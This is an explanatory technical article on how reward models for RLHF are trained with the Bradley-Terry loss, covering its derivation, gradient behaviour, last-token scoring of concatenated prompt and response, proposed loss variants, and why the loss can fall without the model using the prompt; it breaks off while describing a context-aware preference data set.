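# The Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, and how joining prompt and response shapes what they learn

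## What does a reward model read, and what does it return?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one response to it and returns a single number, the score, that estimates how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because the quality they want is hard to express as a formula, but a person comparing two responses can usually say which is better. The model learns from a limited number of these comparisons and can then score new responses faster than any team of annotators could. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) attributes much of ChatGPT's success to this technique.

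### Preference pairs and the feedback pipeline

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, the response a judge chose and the response the judge rejected. The judge may be a paid annotator or another language model. The pair includes no grades and no reason for the choice, so it has the same form whether the chosen response was slightly tidier or the rejected one was dangerously wrong.

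*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used a team of about 40 contractors to label data. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so each label is noisy.

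RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample responses from it, collect preference pairs and train the reward model on them. They then use the reward model's scores to improve the policy, the language model they want to deploy. In the reinforcement learning version, the policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to favor responses with higher scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted from the model it started as, partly to preserve variety in its output and partly to keep that output close to the kind of text the reward model had seen in training. This stage uses no human labels, so any error in the scores directly affects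 the policy's training.

Best-of-N sampling uses the scores without the compute needed to update the policy's weights. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. To compare reward models, researchers often use RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs. It measures within-prompt accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher than the other response to the same prompt.

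### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Reward modelling takes its link between choices and scores from statistics. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for contests between items, which can be chess players, football teams or wines at a tasting. (Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s as a way to evaluate tournaments.) Every item has a hidden strength, a positive number. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

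P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of their contests. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so doubling both doesn't change the probability.

Strengths have to be positive, whereas a neural network most easily produces a number without any such restriction. The usual way round this is to write each strength as the exponential of a score: a = exp(s) and b = exp(t). The formula becomes

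P(A beats B) = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(t)),

and dividing top and bottom by exp(s) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t))) = σ(s − t).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In a reward model the two items are two responses to the same prompt. With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the model's probability for the judge's choice is

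P(y⁺ beats y⁻ under x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that the judge picks the chosen response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher, the gap is negative and the probability falls below 50%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which makes the recorded choices more probable.

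*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced the Bradley-Terry model to deep reinforcement learning. People compared one- to two-second clips of software agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots. Stiennon and colleagues applied the model in 2020 to about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the InstructGPT team extended it to a wide range of instructions in 2022. The clips in a pair generally began from different situations, whereas two summaries in a pair always belong to the same post, and two responses to the same prompt.

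The formula's probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 4.2 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that a judge's preferences can be captured by giving each response to a prompt one score, whichever response it is compared with. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, the model must predict that A beats C at six to one. It cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

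Under the sigmoid, the chance that a judge picks the worse response shrinks toward zero as the gap between the two scores grows, but tired or hurried people also misjudge easy cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted chance of picking the better response at 95%. The plain formula used for language models leaves out this correction, so the predicted chance can approach 100%.

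### From prompt and response to one number

The usual reward model begins its life as an ordinary language model of the transformer type. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes at every position a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In a language model a final layer converts the hidden state into one value for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model predicts the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a linear layer with a single output. If h is the hidden state at the last token of the sequence, the score is

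r(x, y) = w · h + b,

where w is a list of learned weights, as long as h, and b is a constant. The added layer is tiny compared with the network below it. Stiennon and colleagues started it from random values, while the rest of the network kept the weights of a model they had already trained to write summaries. Training then adjusts the whole. Lambert gives this sequence classifier with one output as the default design in open software, and Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, also describes the last-token score combined with the Bradley-Terry loss as the standard recipe.

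Reward models take the score from the last token because only that position has access to the whole prompt and response. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most chat models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the tokens before it. The linear layer could also produce a score at any earlier position, but the standard loss uses only the last one, and the earlier scores are nearly useless. Nikulkov trained seven standard reward models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They ranked 84% to 94% of the test pairs correctly at the final token, but only 48% to 60% halfway through the responses, where guessing would give 50%. Half a response is harder to judge than a whole one, but that explains only part of the drop, because adding a training term that tied the earlier outputs to the final score raised accuracy at the halfway point to as much as 89%.

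Software has to join the prompt and response into a single text before the network can read them. Data sets for chat models usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its author's role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* illustrates how a chat template converts this list into one text, with special markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. This happens before the text is split into tokens. The markers differ between model families, so the same conversation yields different text for different models. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the reward model trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library, applies the template automatically to conversational data.

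In this design, the reward model reads the prompt and response concatenated into one token sequence. It has no separate input for the prompt and no dedicated component for comparing the response with it. Only the markers and the order of the tokens distinguish the prompt from the response.

In this example, the prompt is *Translate "good morning" into French*, the chosen response is "Bonjour.", and the rejected response is "Buongiorno.", which is Italian. The reward model receives this pair as two sequences, which the table shows in full.

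| Part of the sequence | First sequence (chosen) | Second sequence (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | marker for the start of the user's turn | the same marker |
| Prompt | Translate "good morning" into French. | Translate "good morning" into French. |
| Join | markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's | the same markers |
| Response | Bonjour. | Buongiorno. |
| Close | marker for the end of the turn, where the model reads off the score | the same marker, with its own score |

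The two sequences are identical up to the first token of the response. A hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the network computes the same hidden states for the prompt in both cases, apart from any random noise added in training. Any difference between the scores must therefore arise from the first response token onward. At those positions the network can use the word "French" from the prompt, and a good reward model would, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

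The network scores the two sequences in separate passes. Lambert's code calls the model once on the chosen sequence and once on the rejected sequence, and compares the responses only by subtracting one score from the other. "Buongiorno." therefore has no influence on the score for "Bonjour." A generative judge, by contrast, is a language model that can read both responses in one prompt and write out which is better.

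Separate scoring also saves computation. The InstructGPT team put all comparisons for one prompt into a single training step, so nine passes through the network, one for each response, produced the scores for all 36 pairs. They had first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, but each response then appeared in as many as eight different updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

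Programmers also use "concatenate" for stacking the chosen and rejected sequences into one batch, which many programs do to avoid calling the model twice. This is easy to confuse with joining a prompt and its response. A reward-model file on Hugging Face puts the chosen sequences in the first half of the batch and the rejected ones in the second. The training library EasyDeL has a function named "concatenated_inputs" that merges chosen and rejected examples in a similar way for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

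Stacking the chosen and rejected texts adds rows to a table without lengthening any text. Eight preference pairs become sixteen rows, which the program pads to equal length. Attention, the mechanism by which one position in the network draws on others, works within each row and never across rows. The network therefore can't use the chosen response when it scores the rejected one, and the scores are the same as they would be from two separate calls. Joining a prompt and response puts them in the same row, which is the only reason the score can depend on the prompt.

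## How does the loss widen the reward gap?

The Bradley-Terry loss comes from maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing a model's weights so that the recorded observations become as probable as possible. Let d stand for the reward gap of one pair, so that the model gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(d). If the judgments are independent, the probability of all n recorded choices together is

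σ(d₁) × σ(d₂) × … × σ(dₙ).

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without moving its maximum. Reversing the sign makes it a quantity to minimise, and dividing by n gives the average:

L = −(1/n) [log σ(d₁) + log σ(d₂) + … + log σ(dₙ)].

The term for a single pair can also be written as log(1 + exp(−d)). It falls steadily as d rises.

### How hard each pair pushes

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which moves every weight in the network a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of one pair's loss with respect to its gap is

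−exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − σ(d)).

The gap contains the chosen score with a plus sign and the rejected score with a minus sign. Each step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, both with the same force, 1 − σ(d). This pair weight is also the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge didn't make. For the network's weights θ, the chain rule gives

gradient of the pair's loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)],

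where ∇r is the direction in which a small change to θ raises a score fastest.

| Reward gap d | Probability of the judge's choice, σ(d) | Loss | Pair weight, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by one point gets about 15 times as much weight in the gradient as a pair that it ranks correctly by three. This usually helps, because training concentrates on the mistakes, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence late in training. If the model correctly scores one response three points above another but the annotator clicked the wrong one, the recorded gap is −3 and the pair weight is 0.953, about 20 times what it would be with the right label. The weight can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of any single pair.

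### Why the gap keeps growing

The pair weight shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero. For a pair whose label is always the same, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. A gap of 10 has a lower loss than a gap of 5, and a gap of 20 has a lower loss still.

The gap's growth slows sharply as it widens. If training could change one pair's gap independently, with a small, constant learning rate, widening it from 3 to 4 would take about 13 times as many steps as widening it from 0 to 1, and going from 5 to 6 would take about 94 times as many. The gap would then grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Real networks can't change one gap by itself because all pairs share the same weights, and developers stop training long before the gaps become enormous.

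Conflicting labels do create a stopping point. Suppose that a share q of judges prefers response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. The average loss for this pair is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

where d is now A's score minus B's. Its slope is σ(d) − q, which is zero when σ(d) = q, or

d = log(q / (1 − q)).

If 75% of judges prefer A, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10. At 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. This gap measures how strongly the judges agree, and it becomes infinite only when they agree completely.

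Preference data seldom show how widely judges would agree about any one pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that a typical data set compares each response with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. One label can't show whether 60% or 100% of judges would have agreed with it. Only conflicting labels on other pairs that the network represents similarly can limit the reward gap for such a pair. A network able to tell every training pair apart could in principle fit each label, including the wrong ones, and keep widening all the gaps.

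### What cancels in the final layer

The final linear layer, or head, computes the score as w · h + b, so the gap is

d = w · (h⁺ − h⁻).

The constant b has cancelled and receives no gradient from the loss. The gradient for the head's weights is

∂L/∂w = −(1 − σ(d)) × (h⁺ − h⁻).

A pair changes the head's weights only where its two hidden states differ. For the request for French, "Bonjour." was the chosen response and "Buongiorno." the rejected one. Suppose the hidden state has only three numbers, which record that the prompt asks for French, that the response is in French, and that the response is short. The chosen state might be (5, 2, 1) and the rejected state (5, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 2, 0), so this pair changes only the head's second weight. A fourth number that recorded whether the response's language matched the request would also differ between the two states, so the head's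 weight on it would change too.

The layers below the head receive a different signal, which pushes the chosen hidden state along w and the rejected one in the opposite direction, each in proportion to the pair weight. These layers can therefore learn to use the prompt differently at the response tokens, as long as doing so separates the two states.

The size of the head's update is the pair weight multiplied by the distance between the hidden states, so it depends on more than the error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derived an upper bound of the same form for the layers below, assuming that the network's sensitivity to its weights changes smoothly from one hidden state to another. An upper bound doesn't guarantee that the distance matters in practice, so they grouped pairs with nearly equal reward gaps and measured the gradients. Within each group, pairs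 with more distant hidden states had larger gradients.

This leaves some important pairs with weak updates. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request look very different, and their hidden states are far apart. But two programs that differ by a single fatal error have similar hidden states, so the model learns less from them, even when it ranks both pairs equally badly. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the smallest gradients.

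Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a running average of the distance divided by the pair's own distance. This gives close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. Xie and colleagues trained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on two data sets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points across the four combinations of model and data set. Changes in the other categories were small and sometimes negative. On one data set, the larger model lost about 2 points in chat and 1 in safety.

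The evidence that NormBT also helps with instruction following is mixed. It might be expected to help because a response that breaks one condition in the prompt can closely resemble one that meets it. On the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 31.9%. On IFEval, the instruction-following part of another benchmark, accuracy stayed at about 55%.

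### Do spreading hidden states make reward models unreliable?

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the network changes as the gaps grow. A gap can widen because the head's weights get larger, because the hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with the head. In the four models tested, each trained four times, the length of the head's weight vector w stayed close to its starting value of 1, so most of the change had to come from the hidden states. The average distance between the chosen and rejected states rose during training, and so did the spread of distances, with a long tail of pairs that moved very far apart.

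They concluded that over-optimisation comes mainly from the growing spread in the norms (lengths) of the hidden states. By over-optimisation they mean that the reward model's accuracy keeps rising on data like the training set but stalls or falls on unfamiliar prompts and responses. The term more often refers to a policy that raises its scores without getting better.

To limit the spread, they added a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR):

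L + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their explanation of how it works doesn't fit this formula. They give the penalty's push on each response as proportional to that response's own score, so that extreme scores receive the strongest correction. Differentiating the formula gives a push proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response. It moves the chosen and rejected scores together and doesn't directly narrow the gap. The push they describe would come from penalising the average of the squared scores. The measured results don't depend on this explanation, but it leaves the reason for them less certain.

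For the main test, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, then tested with different prompts, responses from different language models, or both. The table shows the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The first column of results gives within-prompt accuracy. The others give Kendall's τ, which compares the model's ranking of four responses with ArmoRM's and is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

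| Loss | Training prompts, familiar response models | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| With the BSR penalty | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Hinge: no push beyond a set gap | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Extra push of chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it | 84.5% | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |

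For all four reward models in this test, BSR did best on every set with new prompts or new response models, although some improvements were tiny. The extra push, which the researchers expected to make the hidden states spread further, did worse than the plain loss. Both results fit their account, but the hinge loss result fits less well. The hinge loss restrains the growth most directly, because it stops widening a gap once the gap reaches a chosen size, yet it clearly beat the plain loss only in the smallest model.

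The plain model's τ also fell much more when the responses came from unfamiliar language models than when the prompts were new. When the response models were already new, changing the prompts too lowered τ by only another 0.005. We would expect this if the scores depended mostly on the style of the responses. But the new prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so they may have been easier to handle than the new response models.

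Results on other benchmarks are less favourable to BSR than the paper's summary suggests. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the strongest penalty, accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, whose responses differ only subtly, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile, because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard pairs, but not the easy ones, predicts a policy's later performance. When Xie and colleagues tried the penalty on their own 2-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench average was 72.23, compared with 72.25 for the plain loss.

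Hong and colleagues also trained a small policy with each reward model. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses and the win rate is corrected for length. The win rate was 9.02% with BSR and 8.41% with the plain loss, a relative gain of 7%. The effect on length was larger, with BSR making responses 39% shorter. The experiments show that BSR narrows the spread of hidden-state norms and often makes rankings more robust. They don't establish that the narrower spread is the cause, because the penalty also fixes the level of the scores, which the plain loss leaves free.

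### Losses that set the size of the gap

An ordinary preference pair doesn't record how strong the preference was, so the plain loss doesn't specify how large the pair's reward gap should be. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) lists this among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model. Some data sets record preference strength, for example as "slightly better" or "much better", and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three ways developers have built this into the loss.

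Meta's Llama 2 subtracts a margin m, set by the preference rating, from the gap before applying the sigmoid. If m is 2, a pair with a gap of 2 has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.12 in the plain loss. HelpSteer2 instead multiplies the loss by a number from 1 to 3, so stronger preferences produce larger gradients at the same gap. The third method replaces the target of 1 with a lower probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

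| Loss for one pair | Force widening the gap | Best gap if the label never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: −log σ(d) | 1 − σ(d) | none |
| Margin: −log σ(d − m) | 1 − σ(d − m) | none |
| Multiplier: −k log σ(d) | k × (1 − σ(d)) | none |
| Soft label: −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p − σ(d) | log(p / (1 − p)) |

Of these, only the soft label sets a finite target. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, because the formula treats a soft label exactly like a panel of judges split in that proportion. With a margin, training keeps widening the gap for longer on strong preferences, but the margin only shifts the loss curve, so the gap can still grow without limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign ratings.

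None of these changes brought a reliable gain in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RewardBench averages were 72.25 for the plain loss, 71.23 with a margin and 72.53 with a multiplier. Label smoothing, which applies the same soft label to every pair, gave 69.95. With the 3-billion-parameter model, they report averages of 75.24 for the plain loss and 74.84 with a multiplier, but the plain loss's four category scores average 74.70, which puts it negligibly behind. They suspect that the margin versions overfit to noisy strength ratings.

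Strength ratings are also expensive to collect, and people use the scales differently. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead infers preference strength from indirect signals such as the time an annotator took to decide, since a quick choice often reflects a strong preference. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, for example among the choices of one annotator. It ranks the preferences in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the model so that the reward gaps follow the same order.

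The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of this ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. Kaufmann and colleagues place an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the end, so that every gap has to be positive. With two comparisons, the probability is

exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1).

The first factor favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. The second is σ(d₂), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, which is the only factor left when a group has just one comparison. The ranking therefore controls the relative sizes of the gaps, but doubling all of them would still lower the loss.

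Preference strength can reveal rankings that nobody recorded. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, B is probably better than C. In tests with artificial data and simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the plain loss using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed that the benefit came from the timing information by also training it on shuffled response times. The networks in these tests had a single hidden layer of 64 units and scored items with a few random attributes, so the percentages may not hold for language models.

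### Does the size of the gap have to be right?

Sun and colleagues prove a result about what the Bradley-Terry loss can recover. They assume that a fixed function turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 (here d is the length of the list, not the reward gap), and that the true score varies smoothly with those numbers. They also assume that very one-sided comparisons are rare. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the error in a suitable network's predicted probabilities shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to

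n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness of the true score and α the rarity of one-sided comparisons. From the probabilities they derive a similar bound for the reward gaps, so the learned scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant.

The theorem is consistent with the unlimited growth described above because, under its assumption about one-sided comparisons, judges disagree often enough for the true gaps to be finite. The bound on the gap error contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 22 when p is 0.953, the probability for a gap of 3. Comparisons between responses of similar quality are therefore more informative about the size of a gap than lopsided ones.

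The theorem has two limits as a guide to practice. The bound weakens quickly as the list of numbers gets longer. If α and β are both 1 and the list has 100 entries, halving the bound takes 2⁵¹ times as many comparisons, and language models use hidden states with thousands of entries. Actual learning may be much faster, since this is an upper bound. The theorem also keeps the function that produces the numbers fixed, whereas training a reward model usually changes the hidden states, as Hong and colleagues measured.

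Their second argument is that a reward model may not need accurate gaps. To select the best response, it only has to rank the responses correctly. They call this order consistency, which means that for any two prompt-response pairs, the learned scores and the true scores agree on which is higher. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true scores satisfies it. For example, best-of-N picks the same response whether the scores are 1, 2 and 5 or their cubes, 1, 8 and 125, even though the reward gaps, and therefore the predicted probabilities, are different.

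By this standard, the Bradley-Terry form is sufficient but not necessary. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), derives the sigmoid by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true score before comparing them, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927, which replaces the sigmoid with another S-shaped curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model, in which each response has a probability distribution of scores instead of a single score.

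Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative that drops the pairing. They train an ordinary classifier on each response with its prompt, labelling the response 1 if the judge chose it and 0 if the judge rejected it. They use the classifier's output before the final sigmoid as the score. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it has ordered them correctly, so reducing its classification errors limits the number of wrongly ordered pairs.

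Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models and existing reward models as simulated annotators. For each prompt, the trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the simulated annotator scored the pick. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when the researchers added wrong labels. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are usually noisier than that, as the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers suggests. These reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show which loss works better when training changes the whole language model.

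Some uses of the scores also need more than their order. Sun and colleagues make their claim for methods such as best-of-N, which choose among candidate responses. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. The average also depends on how far apart the scores are. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a risky action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the mediocre outcome, which a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show.

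## Why can the loss fall without the prompt?

For each pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between their rewards. Whether training teaches a model to use the prompt therefore depends on which parts of the rewards remain after subtraction, and whether those parts can fit the labels without the prompt.

### Three parts of a score

Any score splits into a sum of three parts:

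r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + m(x, y).

The prompt-only part, c(x), is the same for every response to a prompt. The response-only part, g(y), is the same under every prompt. The matching part, m(x, y), depends on how well the response fits the prompt. For a request to translate something into French, c might reflect that translation requests tend to get high scores, g that the response is tidy, and m that it is in French.

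The formula alone doesn't determine c, g and m uniquely. Adding 1 to every c(x) and subtracting 1 from every g(y) leaves all scores unchanged, and any function of x or y alone can be moved into m. A common convention for making the parts unique is to fix a set of prompts and a set of responses, then require m to average zero for each prompt and for each response, and g to average zero overall. Then c(x) is the average score under that prompt, g(y) is the response's average score minus the overall average, and m is the remainder. The table applies this to invented scores for two translations of "good morning".

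| Language requested | Response | Score | c(x) | g(y) | m(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Bonjour. | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| French | Buongiorno. | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Italian | Bonjour. | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Italian | Buongiorno. | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Under the French request, "Bonjour." leads by 4 points: g contributes 1 and m contributes 3. Under the Italian request, g still contributes 1 but m contributes −3, so "Bonjour." trails by 2. These contributions depend on the mix of prompts. If French requests were three times as common as Italian ones, g would contribute 2.5 instead of 1.

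*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different convention. It calls g the prompt-free reward and the rest the prompt-related reward. The gap in g between two responses is set so that, after subtracting it, the model's probability of preferring either response averages 50% over the prompts.

In Mao and colleagues' numerical example, response A scores 1,000,000 under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while response B scores 0 under those rare prompts and 1 under the rest. Averaging the scores puts A ahead by 999 points, although B wins under 99.9% of prompts. Averaging the preferences puts B ahead by about 1 point. Mao and colleagues attribute this reversal to arbitrary shifts in score from one prompt to another. But both averages here cover the same prompts, so any such shift cancels. A comes out ahead on average score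 because its enormous lead under a few prompts outweighs B's small lead under the rest. The shifts do distort plain averages when the two responses come with different sets of prompts.

### What cancels and what remains

Subtracting the rejected score from the chosen one gives

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)] + [m(x, y⁺) − m(x, y⁻)].

The part of the score that depends only on the prompt, c(x), is the same for both responses, so it cancels exactly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that adding any c(x) to a reward model's scores leaves the loss, the within-prompt accuracy and the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. Training a model to predict numerical ratings constrains c(x) more, because the loss penalises scores that are too high or too low for a whole prompt. With preference pairs alone, c(x) can take any value, which matters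 when comparing scores between prompts.

The prompt still affects the loss after this cancellation, because the matching part also depends on the prompt and its difference stays in the gap. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore note that one can't predict from the cancellation how a trained model will treat a response under the wrong prompt. Showing that a model could ignore the prompt altogether also requires showing that g can fit the labels without m.

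### One prompt per pair

Mao and colleagues point out that there are far more possible responses than any data set can contain, so different records typically contain different response pairs. The loss falls as long as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair grows, and a model can widen that gap by judging the responses alone. In their conference slides, they note that the gap may grow only because the model has learned to tell the two responses apart.

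Suppose that every response in the training data occurs with only one prompt. For any reward model, even one that uses the prompt perfectly, we can list the score it gives each response under that response's prompt. Each response then has a single score, which can be looked up without the prompt. These scores produce the same gap as the original model on every training pair, and therefore the same loss.

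The loss can often fall without the prompt even when the same response appears in several records. Suppose the judge preferred a stock refusal to a set of instructions when the request was to build a bomb, but preferred a recipe to the same refusal when the request was for a cake recipe. Although the refusal won once and lost once, a model could score the recipe 2, the refusal 0 and the bomb instructions −2, whatever the prompt, and get a gap of 2 on both records. Response-only scores can rank every pair correctly unless the choices form a loop, such as A over B under one prompt, B over C under another and C over A under a third. The shortest loop is a single pair with opposite labels under two prompts.

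The same fact limits what anyone can learn about the two parts from the data. Mao and colleagues estimate the gap in g as a weighted combination of the model's preference under the pair's own prompt and its preferences under other prompts. If the pair's own prompt gets all the weight, the entire gap counts as response-only. They call this estimate pessimistic because a preference observed under one prompt might depend on that prompt, but nothing in the data confirms that it does.

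### A worked example

Suppose that in one record the prompt is a request for "good morning" in French, and the judge chose "Bonjour." over "Buongiorno." In another, the prompt is a request for the capital of Australia, and the judge chose "Canberra." over "Sydney." A scorer can ignore both prompts and give "Bonjour." and "Canberra." 2 points each and the other two responses 0. The gap is then 2 on both records, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.127 per pair, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

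In a third record, the prompt asks for "good morning" in Italian and the judge chose "Buongiorno." over "Bonjour." The same scorer has a gap of −2 here and a loss of 2.127. Changing its scores can't make it fit both the French and Italian records, because the response-only gap between "Bonjour." and "Buongiorno.", d, is the same under either prompt. The opposite labels act like an evenly split panel of judges, so the loss is lowest at d = 0, where each record has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. A matching part can lower the loss further by adding 2 to the gap in favour of "Bonjour." under the French request and 2 in favour of "Buongiorno." under the Italian one.

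| Record | Original scores, 2 and 0 | Best response-only scores for the translations | With a matching part |
|---|---|---|---|
| French: Bonjour. over Buongiorno. | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Capital: Canberra. over Sydney. | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Italian: Buongiorno. over Bonjour. | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Average loss | 0.794 | 0.504 | 0.127 |

The gradients change in the same way. At d = 0, both translation records have a pair weight of 0.5. They change the weight on a feature such as "the response is in French" by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. A feature that records whether the response is in the requested language has a higher value for the chosen response in both records, so both increase its weight.

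Larger data sets can have the same property. Suppose the chosen response in every record is the prompt's own response, the rejected one comes from another prompt, and each response is rejected exactly once. Each g(y) is then added once and subtracted once across the gaps, so the response-only gaps sum to zero. Because the loss curve bends upward, the average loss can't fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing, however elaborate g is.

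### Reversed labels in practice

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to create a data set of response pairs whose preference labels reverse when the context changes. The context is extra text that accompanies the prompt. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional facts and history, the other for the economic impact on the food industry, and each favours a different response. The set contains 10,167 paired records for training and 1,000 for testing.

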